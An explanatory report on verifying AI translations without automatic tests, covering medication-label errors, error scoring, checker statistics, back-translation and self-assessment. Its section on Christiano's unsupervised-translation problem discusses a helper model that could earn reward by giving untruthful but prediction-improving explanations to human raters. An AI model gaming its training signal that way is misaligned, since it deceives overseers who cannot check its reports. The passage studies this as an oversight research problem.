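# Checking AI translation when no automatic test exists: human sign-off, comparison between models and model self-assessment

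## Why a translation cannot be tested the way code can

Machine translation uses software to convert text from one language into another. Specialised programs did this for decades, and large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of it too. The sender often cannot read the translation and the recipient often cannot read the original, so neither can tell whether the two match. Anyone who needs to know has to ask a qualified person to review the text, compare translations from several models, or ask the model to look for its own mistakes.

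In one case, a prescription for liraglutide (Victoza) injection pens carried the English instruction "inject once daily as directed," but the pharmacy's computer system printed a Spanish label that began "Inyectar 3 veces al dia" (inject three times a day). According to *Lost in Translation* (2024), a medication-safety site's notice based on a pharmacist's report, the pharmacy dispensed the drug several times before anyone discovered the mistake. The site did not know whether the patient was harmed.

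In *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels*, Sharif and Tse (2010) found at least one error in half of the labels that commercial translation programs had generated. In one case, "once a day" had become eleven times a day, because *once* is the Spanish word for eleven. Anyone who reads both languages would catch that mistake in seconds, but pharmacies often have nobody who does. According to Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010), nearly all the pharmacies in the survey had a pharmacist check the printed labels, but most of those pharmacists were not fluent in Spanish. They could confirm that a label had the right patient and drug, but not that the directions were correct.

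### What running a program supplies

Code from an AI model is easier to check than a translation because even someone who can't read the code can run it. Checking an output by running it is called verification by execution. The most common form is the unit test, a short program that gives a piece of code an input and compares the result with the answer the programmer expects. If a function should convert pounds to kilograms, a test can give it 100 and check that it returns 45.36. Mathematicians can similarly use proof checkers, programs that accept a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by fixed rules.

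A code test takes almost no effort to run, and anyone can repeat it after every change. The result doesn't depend on the author's opinion of the code. A function meant to convert pounds to kilograms fails if it returns 220 for 100 pounds, even if the model that wrote it expressed complete confidence in it.

Tests specify only part of what a program should do, though, and they can leave out a lot. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding, consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each problem in the original SWE-bench comes with tests that fail until the fault is fixed, plus regression tests, which check that everything else still works. A model's patch has to pass them all. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how people judge such patches. METR, an organisation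 that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them which patches came from an AI.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches that METR had mixed in, all of which the projects had previously accepted. They rejected some AI patches over style and project standards, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. The agents had one attempt each with no chance to revise, and later models have overtaken the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half may not hold for current systems.

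In the same study, a failed test was much better evidence than a passed one. METR also showed the maintainers some failed patches for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers wrote many of these tests to validate one particular change, so a different but equally good solution can fail them. Proof checkers guarantee only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician still has to judge whether that statement captures the question people cared about.

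Code has no complete automatic check either, but a machine can observe how code behaves when it runs. The closest equivalent for a translation is what a reader understands and then does, and nobody can test that without a reader.

### Many right answers, and fluent wrong ones

Translators call the original text the source text and its translation the target text. A segment is the unit that people translate and score, usually a sentence or a paragraph. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) points out that the set of correct translations for each input is large and usually unknown. A unit test that compares the target text with one stored answer would therefore fail other correct translations. For example, "Take with food" can be translated into Spanish as "Tómelo con comida", "Tómese con alimentos" or "Tome este medicamento durante las comidas".

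Researchers do score translations against a stored answer, a human translation that they call a reference translation. Early automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases that the two have in common. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes this approach as severely limited because it penalises correct translations whose wording differs from the reference.

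A metric that counts shared words also lets bad translations through. "Do not take with food" contains all three words of "take with food", in order, so it may get a decent score as a version of that phrase. Yanjun Gao of the University of Colorado gives this example in *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026). The article describes a study in which her group compared automated scores of AI translations into Spanish with clinicians' judgements. The scores often failed to reflect mistranslated medication instructions and mistakes involving negation or urgency. Newer metrics use a language model's internal representation of each text to compare meanings rather than words, but the researchers noted that general-purpose versions may not reliably distinguish "daily" from "twice daily".

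Even a complete list of correct translations would suit only one purpose and one kind of reader. The organisers of the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition now attach instructions to each text that describe what a correct translation should be like, for instance how formal it should be or whether it should reproduce the author's style. WMT (2026) encourages developers of automatic evaluators to use these instructions too. Kocmi (2026) told a participant on the competition's mailing list that human annotators would see the same instructions and that following them would improve a system's score. In a hospital, the reader matters more than the style. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had medical translators review AI output. The translators marked unexplained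 acronyms and unfamiliar jargon as potentially harmful to patients, though a doctor might see nothing wrong with the same sentence.

Broken code often crashes or produces an error message, but a wrong translation can read perfectly well, which makes the lack of a test dangerous. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors from a set of AI and human translations. In one, a patient who asks what to expect after surgery is told to expect "changes in poetry". The translation is grammatical, but the original said "changes in sensation". *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) includes a Chinese translation of a warning about the blood thinner Coumadin, which told the patient that their soybean level was too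 high and that they should take no more soybean until the doctor had reviewed the results. Bilingual volunteers in that study gave the translations a mean fluency of 4.2 out of 5, yet only 82.5% of the translations kept the overall meaning. The study used Google Translate as it was in 2019 and 2020, so its error rate is out of date, but fluency and accuracy are still separate properties, and a reader with only the target text can judge only its fluency.

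A reader's sense of having understood a translation also doesn't show that the translation is correct. In *Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* (Ako, Sugawara and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in Hiroshima read Google-translated drug information. The seven Indonesian readers reported that it was easy to understand, but they tended to choose wrong answers about two of the three drugs more often than the other groups did. This is weak supporting evidence, because the group was small and nobody checked the translations themselves, so the wrong answers may have come from the questions or something else.

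### What a program can check in a translation

Some properties of a translation don't need a reader, and a program can test them as cheaply as it tests code.

Numbers are the clearest example. A program can list the digits in the source text and in the translation and flag any difference. This would probably have flagged the liraglutide label, since the English instruction contains no digits and the Spanish one contains a 3. A program can also check placeholders, which are codes such as {patient_name} that software later replaces with real data. A translation that drops or alters one will print nonsense. Given a list of required terms, a program can look for the approved equivalent of each; with "Coumadin" on the list, the soybean sentence would have failed. It can also look for missing segments by counting sentences or comparing lengths. A sentence count would catch one of the errors in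 Martos and colleagues' study, where the translation of a plan for a patient whose symptoms are getting worse kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the next sentence, which tells the patient to take rescue and controller medicines.

A program could also test for some cruder faults. Taira and colleagues' first Farsi worksheet ran from left to right, which made it illegible, and a clinician who did not know the script might have handed it to a patient. Freitag and colleagues remark that a program can easily correct minor punctuation errors.

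These tests raise false alarms. A good translator may write "2 veces al día" for "twice a day", and the digit comparison will flag it. In languages whose nouns change their endings, a search for the dictionary form of a required term will miss correct uses of it. The errors the tests let through are more serious. If a program leaves the English word *once* in a Spanish label, the patient reads it as "eleven", and there is no digit to compare. In an invented example, the source text is "Do not take more than 2 tablets of ibuprofen in 24 hours", and the translation means "Do not take fewer than 2 tablets of ibuprofen in 24 hours". The translation turns a maximum dose into a minimum, but it passes every test because the numbers and drug name are correct and the sentence is complete and about the right length.

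These tests are to a translation roughly what spelling and formatting checks are to a program. Failing one is a good reason to look again, but passing them all is very little evidence that the meaning is right, and errors in meaning are the ones that can hurt someone.

### What people use instead

To check the meaning, people use three substitutes for an automatic test. In human review, a qualified person compares the translation with the source text and signs it off. By signing off, a named person declares the translation fit for use and can be held accountable for that judgment. The law requires such a review in some settings. Cross-model comparison uses a second model, or the agreement among several, to find likely errors. Its value depends on error correlation, which is how much two checkers tend to be wrong on the same items. In self-assessment, a model judges its own translation. This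 is the cheapest of the three methods and the furthest from the independence of a unit test.

In post-editing, a human translator corrects a machine translation rather than only passing or failing it. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) compares raw ChatGPT-4o output, post-edited output and professional translation for children's hospital discharge instructions in six languages. Post-editing also makes it less clear what counts as a reference translation. In WMT's current test data, human translators wrote some references from scratch, while others are post-edited or unedited machine output.

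Quality estimation scores a translation automatically from the source and target texts, without a reference translation. It is the only kind of automatic score available to a pharmacy printing a new label, since a pharmacy with a trustworthy reference would print that instead. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a translation or list its errors, with or without a reference. Back-translation means translating the target text back into the source language, so that a person who reads only the source language can compare the result with the original. A close match is weaker evidence of an accurate translation than it seems.

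### How people score a translation

To test whether any of these checks works, researchers need a measure of translation quality, which they get from human annotators. The most detailed scheme in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks every error in a segment and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. In this report, a major error changes, hides or loses the meaning for the reader, while a minor error leaves the message intact. A formula then turns the marks into a score. Freitag and colleagues set the weights that most later work has adopted: 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. They also gave 25 points to a segment too garbled to analyse, and none to matters of taste.

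In an invented example, the source text is "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Call us if you feel dizzy." The translation is "Tome una tableta dos veces al mes con comida. Llamenos si se siente mareado", with no final full stop.

| Error | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "al mes" (a month) instead of "al día" (a day) | Major | 5 |
| "Llamenos" lacks its accent ("Llámenos") | Minor | 1 |
| No final full stop | Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
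| Total | | 6.1 |

A perfect segment scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 25, so 6.1 is toward the better end. Some researchers use negative scores so that higher is better. If a second annotator thinks the missing accent is too trivial to mark, that person's total is 5.1 and the segment's score is the average, 5.6. Annotators often disagree in this way, including about more serious errors.

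The weights are conventions. WMT's 2026 task for automatic evaluators starts from a perfect 100 and subtracts 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, with no lower penalty for punctuation. The same three errors then lose 15 points, so a label that would have the patient take two tablets a month instead of about sixty scores 85 out of 100, which looks respectable. Under Freitag and colleagues' weights, five misspelt words carry the same penalty as one wrong dose. The scores work well for ranking translation systems over thousands of segments, which is what researchers designed them for. The list of major errors is more useful than the total for deciding whether a particular text is safe to hand over.

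MQM scores also allow some comparison between human and machine work. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators annotate news texts that three human translators and seven machine systems had translated into German. The human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 error points a segment, and the best machine system, from 2020, averaged 2.02. Machine systems have improved since. The human translations contained errors even though they were the reference translations, the nearest thing the field has to an answer key.

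Because MQM needs annotators with special training, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a simpler scheme, ESA. The annotator marks each faulty stretch of text as a minor or major error, without choosing a category, and then, with those errors in view, gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. In one of their examples, the German translation of a gardening text about collards, kale and chard had lard in place of the chard and cabbages in place of the collards, and the annotator gave it 17. Having a person choose the score also avoids a problem with the MQM formula, in which penalties grow with length. A segment with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same text printed twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. Professional annotators at WMT in 2025 used ESA for all but two of the language pairs they evaluated, according to Kocmi,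 Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

### Measuring a checker

Once human annotators have marked the errors, researchers can measure how many of them a checker finds. The checker could be a program, a model or another person. Suppose the annotators found a major error in 10 of a document's 100 segments, and the checker flags 8 segments, including 6 of those 10.

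Precision is the share of the flags that are right: 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the real errors that the checker flagged: 6 out of 10, or 60%. The checker has raised two false alarms and missed four bad segments. It is easy to get a high figure for one of the two by giving up on the other. A checker that flags all 100 segments has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, and it has told the user nothing. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines the two and stays low if either is low:

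F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first checker scores 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67, and the one that flags everything scores 0.18. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe balancing precision and recall as a persistent challenge for systems that automatically mark translation errors.

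Scoring a checker is more complicated when it has to mark the exact words that are wrong, because it may mark three words where the annotator marked five. WMT's 2026 rules give partial credit for overlap and count a minor error as a quarter of a major one.

F1 also treats a false alarm and a missed error as equally bad. On a drug label, a missed error is worse because it can reach the patient, whereas a false alarm takes a translator a few minutes to check. A pharmacy would want to know the recall on major errors first, and then how many false alarms it would have to accept to achieve that recall.

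## What a warning, an agreement or a round trip can prove

Recall and precision describe a checker's record over many segments. A pharmacist holding one flagged label needs to know how likely that label is to be wrong, which also depends on how common errors were before anyone checked.

### Flags and missing flags

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 translated segments contain a major error, and that a detector catches 70% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the good segments. It flags 35 of the 50 bad segments and 95 of the 950 good ones. About 27% of the flagged segments (35 of 130) therefore contain a major error, compared with about 1.7% of the unflagged ones (15 of 870).

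A false-alarm rate of 10% means that 10% of good segments get flagged, not that 10% of flags are wrong. Here nearly three flags in four are wrong, because there are 19 good segments for every bad one.

More generally, let p be the share of segments with a major error, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Then:

Share of flagged segments that are wrong = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Share of unflagged segments that are wrong = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

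Both shares fall as errors become rarer, if the detector stays the same:

| Segments with a major error | Flagged segments that are wrong | Unflagged segments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 0.34% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

In every row, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 7, because the detector flags 70% of bad segments and 10% of good ones. The absence of a flag divides the odds by 3, because the detector passes 30% of bad segments and 90% of good ones. Only the starting odds differ. At an error rate of 5%, they are 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 7 to 19. At 0.1%, they are 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to 7 to 999.

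Warnings are therefore less likely to be right when the translation system is better. When 1% of segments are bad, a translator must check about 15 flags to find one major error. The real figures could be worse than those in the table, because a better system probably removes the crude errors first and leaves the subtle ones, which detectors are more likely to miss. If recall dropped to 40% with 1% of segments bad, only 3.9% of flags would be right, and the share of bad segments among the unflagged would double to 0.67%.

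In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) ran into this problem with farm machinery manuals. A checker trained on such manuals caught 91% of the errors planted in a test set where every item contained an error. It also flagged 3.4% of the manufacturer's unaltered translations. Oksanen checked 20 of the Finnish flags, and most were false alarms caused by wording peculiar to Finnish. The sample is small, but mostly false alarms is what we would expect if real errors were rare. If one in 200 of the unaltered passages had a real error and the checker caught 91% of those errors, they would account for only about 13% of its flags.

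Missing flags also need careful interpretation in long documents. In a document of 100 segments, the detector in the first example would leave about 87 unflagged, each with a 1.7% chance of a major error. If errors fall independently, the chance that at least one of the 87 has a major error is about 78%. In practice, a mistranslated term often recurs, so errors cluster and the chance is somewhat lower, but it is still far too high to treat a document as safe because each unflagged segment is probably fine.

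### When several checkers agree

A second and third opinion can make a flag much more believable. Suppose three detectors, each as good as the one above, make their mistakes independently. Each flag multiplies the odds of an error by 7, so three flags multiply them by 343, and a segment with a 5% chance of being wrong now has a 95% chance. The benefit depends on how many flags the user requires before acting:

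| Rule for flagging a segment | Major errors caught | Flagged segments that are wrong | Unflagged segments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70% | 27% | 1.7% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 16% | 0.2% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 60% | 1.2% |
| All three | 34% | 95% | 3.3% |

A pharmacy that fears missed errors would act on any single flag and accept the extra work. The majority rule is better than a single detector on every measure, and it illustrates a theorem that the mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under those conditions, a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and with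 enough voters it is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five is right 94% of the time.

Adding detectors to a majority vote lowers the share of errors caught when each detector catches less than half of them. If three independent detectors each catch 40% of a subtle kind of error, a majority vote catches only 35%, while acting whenever at least one detector raises a flag catches 78%.

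Independence is the harder condition to meet. Voters in a secret ballot do not influence each other, but they can still make the same mistake if they heard the same misleading witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and shared working conditions among the common causes of such errors. In an invented example, a patient's discharge sheet includes the sentence "You cannot drink too much water after this procedure." The doctor meant that the patient should drink as much as possible, but a model translates the sentence as a warning against drinking too much. Three other models that interpret the English the same way will all approve the translation, although none copied another.

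The checkers' remaining mistakes may well be independent if we consider only cases that share the same common causes, for example only sentences as misleading as this one. But each checker is more likely to be wrong than right on such sentences, so adding checkers makes a wrong majority more likely.

### How many independent checkers a group is worth

The error correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if knowing where one checker is wrong doesn't help you predict where another is wrong, and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same segments.

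To see what it does to a group, score each checker 1 on a segment that it gets wrong and 0 on one that it gets right. Let v be the variance of that score, and suppose every pair of checkers has the correlation ρ. The sum of n such scores has the variance nv + n(n − 1)ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent checkers has the variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent checkers whose average would be equally steady:

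Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three checkers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones, ten count as 1.8, and a hundred as 1.98. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case, however many checkers are added. With a correlation of 0.1, three checkers count as 2.5 and ten as 5.3, so finding a checker that makes different mistakes helps more than adding several similar ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had reached the same general conclusion, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, to language models and finds that nine judges provide two effective votes.

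Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not tell you how often a majority vote will be right, and a small calculation shows why. Three checkers might each be wrong on 20 segments out of 100, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. If all three are wrong together on 12 segments and each is wrong alone on 8 more, the majority is wrong on 12 segments, fewer than any one checker. If all three are wrong together on only 4 segments and exactly two are wrong on 24 others, the majority is wrong on 28, more than any one checker. The correlation and the effective number of 1.5 are the same in both cases. Anyone who relies on a vote therefore needs some segments with known answers to measure how often the vote is right.

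### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the output that most versions agree on. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog The Shape of Code, dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs do fail independently. This mattered for the safety of systems such as the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

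Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

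Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities, so using two universities did not help. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others overlooked one of the arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. The programmers had not worked on the problem together, but they had the same gaps in their knowledge of mathematics.

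The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. Proponents of the method also attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The study had concluded only that voting might still improve reliability, but by less than engineers would calculate if they assumed independent failures.

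Voting among programs is also simpler than comparing translations, because a machine can check whether two programs produce the same output. Two correct translations usually differ in wording, so a person or another model has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

Where translations can be compared exactly, agreement is strong evidence that they are correct. Suppose two models independently get a dose wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong doses. When they give the same dose, it is wrong about once in 3,600 cases. If they instead only judge whether an existing translation is correct, and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, they are wrong about once in 360 cases when they agree, because there is only one wrong answer to agree on. So it makes sense to have a second model translate the text without seeing the first translation, at least for numbers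 and names. This won't catch errors in sentences that both models misread in the same way.

### A translation that comes back intact

Back-translation appeals to people who can read only the original. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives two examples from Babelfish, a free online translator of the time, that show why the result can mislead.

Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", which replaces "tit" with a bird, leaves "tat" in English and means nothing to a Portuguese reader. Yet it translated this back into English as "tit for tat". It also translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, but translated the Italian back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Someone who read only English and judged by these round trips would have accepted the bad Portuguese translation and rejected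 the acceptable Italian one.

A round trip tests whether the second translation can undo the first, not whether the first is good. A code that replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet passes the test perfectly, even though the encoded text is unreadable. Words that the system leaves untranslated pass for the same reason. If a Spanish drug label still contains the English word *once*, a back-translator may copy the word, and the resulting English label looks perfect.

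A system used in both directions can also make the same mistake twice. In an invented example, a model translates "Are you constipated?" as "¿Está constipado?", which in Spain asks whether the patient has a cold. If the model treats the two words as equivalent, it will turn the Spanish back into "Are you constipated?" A different model that translates the Spanish word correctly would return "Do you have a cold?", and the doctor would see the problem. A round trip can still catch some serious errors. In Taira and colleagues' Chinese example, "soybean" replaced "Coumadin", and translating the Chinese back would probably have returned "soybean" too.

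A round trip is another detector in the base-rate calculation. Its recall is the share of errors still visible after back-translation, and its false alarms are the good translations that back-translation damages. Oksanen sorts the outcomes for a planted error into three groups. The back-translation can reproduce the error so that the English reader sees it, hide the error by restoring the original meaning, or garble the passage so that neither the original meaning nor the error appears.

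A more capable back-translator does not necessarily catch more errors. It damages fewer good translations, but it may also be better at guessing what the author meant when the translation is wrong. In one of Oksanen's test items, the English manual states that a tractor's empty weight "must" be greater than the machine's, but the altered Finnish only recommends it. A model trained on hundreds of such manuals may write "must" regardless of the Finnish. When Oksanen trained a back-translator on the manufacturer's own manuals, it hid many more of the planted errors than before, although its scores on standard measures of translation quality went up. The training had rewarded it for reproducing the English manual, whereas a checker should translate the Finnish as written, including any errors.

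Even two good human translators would not reproduce the original word for word, as Somers points out, so the reader has to judge whether a difference in wording matters. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, see it as an advantage that the judge needs no knowledge of the other language, because the original and the back-translation are both in English. This is useful for languages that few people or models know well. They use round trips to compare models over many sentences, so some of the accidents average out. Averaging cannot help a doctor who is checking one discharge sheet. It also does not remove reversible mistakes, so a model that makes them consistently will get too high a score.

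Users can reduce the risk by choosing a back-translator that is unrelated to the first system, has not seen the original and has instructions to translate literally, even where the text seems wrong. If the result differs in meaning from the original, one of the two translations is wrong, and a bilingual person has to find out which. A match is much weaker evidence that the translation is right, and it does not show whether the target text is grammatical, polite or even legible. Taira and colleagues' Farsi worksheet, whose text ran in the wrong direction, could have passed this check.

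### A model that checks its own translation

The model that wrote "¿Está constipado?" will probably approve it on review, because it will again treat the word as meaning "constipated". The basic argument against self-assessment is that the gap in knowledge that caused an error also hides it. The translator's and checker's errors are then almost perfectly correlated, so a second pass by the same model adds little evidence. Knight and Leveson's programmers spent an average of about 27 hours each debugging and testing their own work, but a programmer who did not know that cosines could cause trouble had no reason to test for it.

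The usual reply is that checking can be easier than producing. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. The same is true of parts of translation. A language model writes a translation piece by piece and can drop a sentence or a "not". When it reviews the result, it has both complete texts and a narrower question to answer. If the model can translate "not" correctly and merely dropped it, a second look has a good chance of finding the omission.

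A sudoku is easy to check because its rules provide a test that doesn't depend on the solver's skill. No such rule can settle whether "constipado" is the right word. A checker needs the same knowledge of Spanish as the translator, so checking is no easier than translating. The argument for self-assessment therefore holds only for slips, where the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it, and not for gaps, where it never had the knowledge.

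Suppose a model's translation contains 50 major errors, of which 30 are slips and 20 come from gaps, and that each review catches 80% of the remaining slips and 5% of the remaining gaps. The first review finds 25 errors, the second about 6 and the third about 2. Around 17 errors are left, nearly all of them from gaps, and further reviews would catch few of them. A final review that found nothing would mostly show that the model can't recognise any errors that remain.

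A model may also translate well without being good at spotting errors. Burkert and colleagues asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Models that translated competently did little better than chance, and they tended to accept bad sentences. Linguists had picked the sentences because current models found them hard, and the errors were in grammar rather than meaning, so the result probably exaggerates the weakness in ordinary use. But people who write a language well can usually tell when a sentence in it is wrong, and it isn't safe to assume the same of a model.

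New information can let a model check for an error it would otherwise miss. If the user supplies a medical glossary that translates "constipated" as "estreñido", the model only has to compare its own word with the glossary's. The improvement then comes from the glossary, and whoever wrote it has done part of the checking.

### When nobody reads the source language

Everything so far has assumed that a bilingual person exists somewhere, even if the pharmacy or hospital cannot reach one in time. That person can settle disputes and, just as importantly, measure how good the other checks are. Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. His *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020) considers what happens when no bilingual person exists.

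He imagines a language model that becomes fluent in English and Klingon after training on a great deal of text in each, with no translations between them and no bilingual speakers. In some sense it must know what many Klingon sentences mean, but it isn't clear how to train it to report those meanings, and its uncertainty about them, honestly. The standard method is to have people rate a model's answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. Here the raters know no Klingon, so they cannot tell which of two explanations of a sentence is better.

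Christiano also considers debate, a proposed method in which two models argue for different answers before a human judge. One model claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success", and the other that it means "minor success". They could quote passages containing the word, but each is only weak evidence, and to interpret it they would have to agree on what the other words mean. A model may also be unable to produce the evidence behind its intuition, just as a fluent Spanish speaker cannot list all the sentences from which they learned a particular word.

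Christiano offers a possible way out, which he calls a "vague hope". A helper model explains Klingon phrases to a person, who uses the explanations to predict the next word of a Klingon text. Training rewards the helper when the predictions are good, on the theory that true explanations help people predict. The person later uses the same helper to judge translations. But a helper can improve the predictions without explaining anything truthfully. One commenter imagined a Klingon list of fruit in which the next word is "pineapple". The helper could claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the person would guess correctly. Christiano acknowledged that the scheme depends on favouring the right kind of helper from the start, and that nobody had a credible way to do that.

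People who want to understand whales actually face this problem. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* that translation may be possible without any matched texts if the communication system is complex enough. A related version, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication*, names two conditions. There must be a way to estimate how plausible a sentence is as a translation from the source language, and most alterations of a correct translation must be rated implausible. Codebreakers rely on something similar, because many keys will turn a three-letter message into a word, but only one is likely to turn a long message into sensible prose.

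Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) turn this idea into a test in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*. They give three English "translations" of a text in Santali, an Indian language. One is about a religion, one about a railway line and one about wild animals. All three read well enough, so a reader who knows no Santali cannot tell from fluency which one is real.

In their test, the translator receives a conversation or article one segment at a time, without seeing the rest. A language model then compares the translated segments in their original order with the same segments shuffled, and picks the version that makes more sense. The score is the share of comparisons in which it picks the original order, so guessing gives 0.5. A translator that invents a fluent passage for each segment cannot make the passages follow from one another, because it never sees them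 together. If the model consistently picks the original order, the translation must have preserved some of the meaning.

Paradise and colleagues checked the test on human languages with little text online, where they could compare its results with another measure. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages, and GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs. For the other measure, GPT-4 scored the translations against the English versions of the articles. When the researchers averaged the results for each translating model, the two measures had a correlation of 0.96. For individual articles, it was only 0.54. For ten artificial languages that GPT-5 had designed to be unlike human ones, the correlation across models was 0.78.

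So the test seems good at ranking translators but much less good at judging a single text. Some of its weakness on single articles may come from the comparison, because the English articles were often not direct translations of the others. But the comparison was itself a language model's score, and no bilingual people checked the translations.

The test can score a good translation too low or a bad one too high. If cows only ever exchange "I'm here. Where are you?", a perfect translation makes equal sense in any order, so it scores 0.5. A translator that gets only the numbers right can score perfectly if every segment starts with a number and the numbers increase.

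The closest equivalent to testing a program by running it would be to play sounds to a whale and see whether it reacts as the translation predicts. Such experiments can disturb the animals. Paradise and colleagues argue mathematically that, while translations are still rough, a translator can learn nearly as much from inexpensive observations as from experiments, but they list fine distinctions as an exception. If a translator consistently confused "great success" with "minor success", most conversations would still read in a sensible order, as would most discharge sheets that gave the wrong dose.

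## How often people and automatic evaluators find the same errors

Where bilingual annotators are available, researchers can test an automatic evaluator by having it and several people check the same translations, then comparing the results. WMT does this every year. For the 2026 competition, 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 translation systems, according to *In the Blind*'s (2026) count of the released data.

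An evaluator can be good enough to show a company which translation system is better on average, but nearly useless to a pharmacist who needs to know whether a particular label is safe to hand over. This is because the evaluator's random mistakes cancel out over many segments but not within one.

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, so a translation that gets 80 from one annotator could easily get 65 or 95 from another. If those deviations are independent, averaging over 400 translations reduces them to 15.6 / √400, or about 0.8 points. A three-point difference between two systems would then probably show up, though it wouldn't in a single translation.

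### How researchers measure agreement

For scores, a common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much annotators disagree about the same segments with how much they would disagree if someone had shuffled their scores at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative if the annotators systematically contradict each other. By convention, researchers want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues use this threshold but suspect it is unrealistic for a task as hard as marking translation errors.

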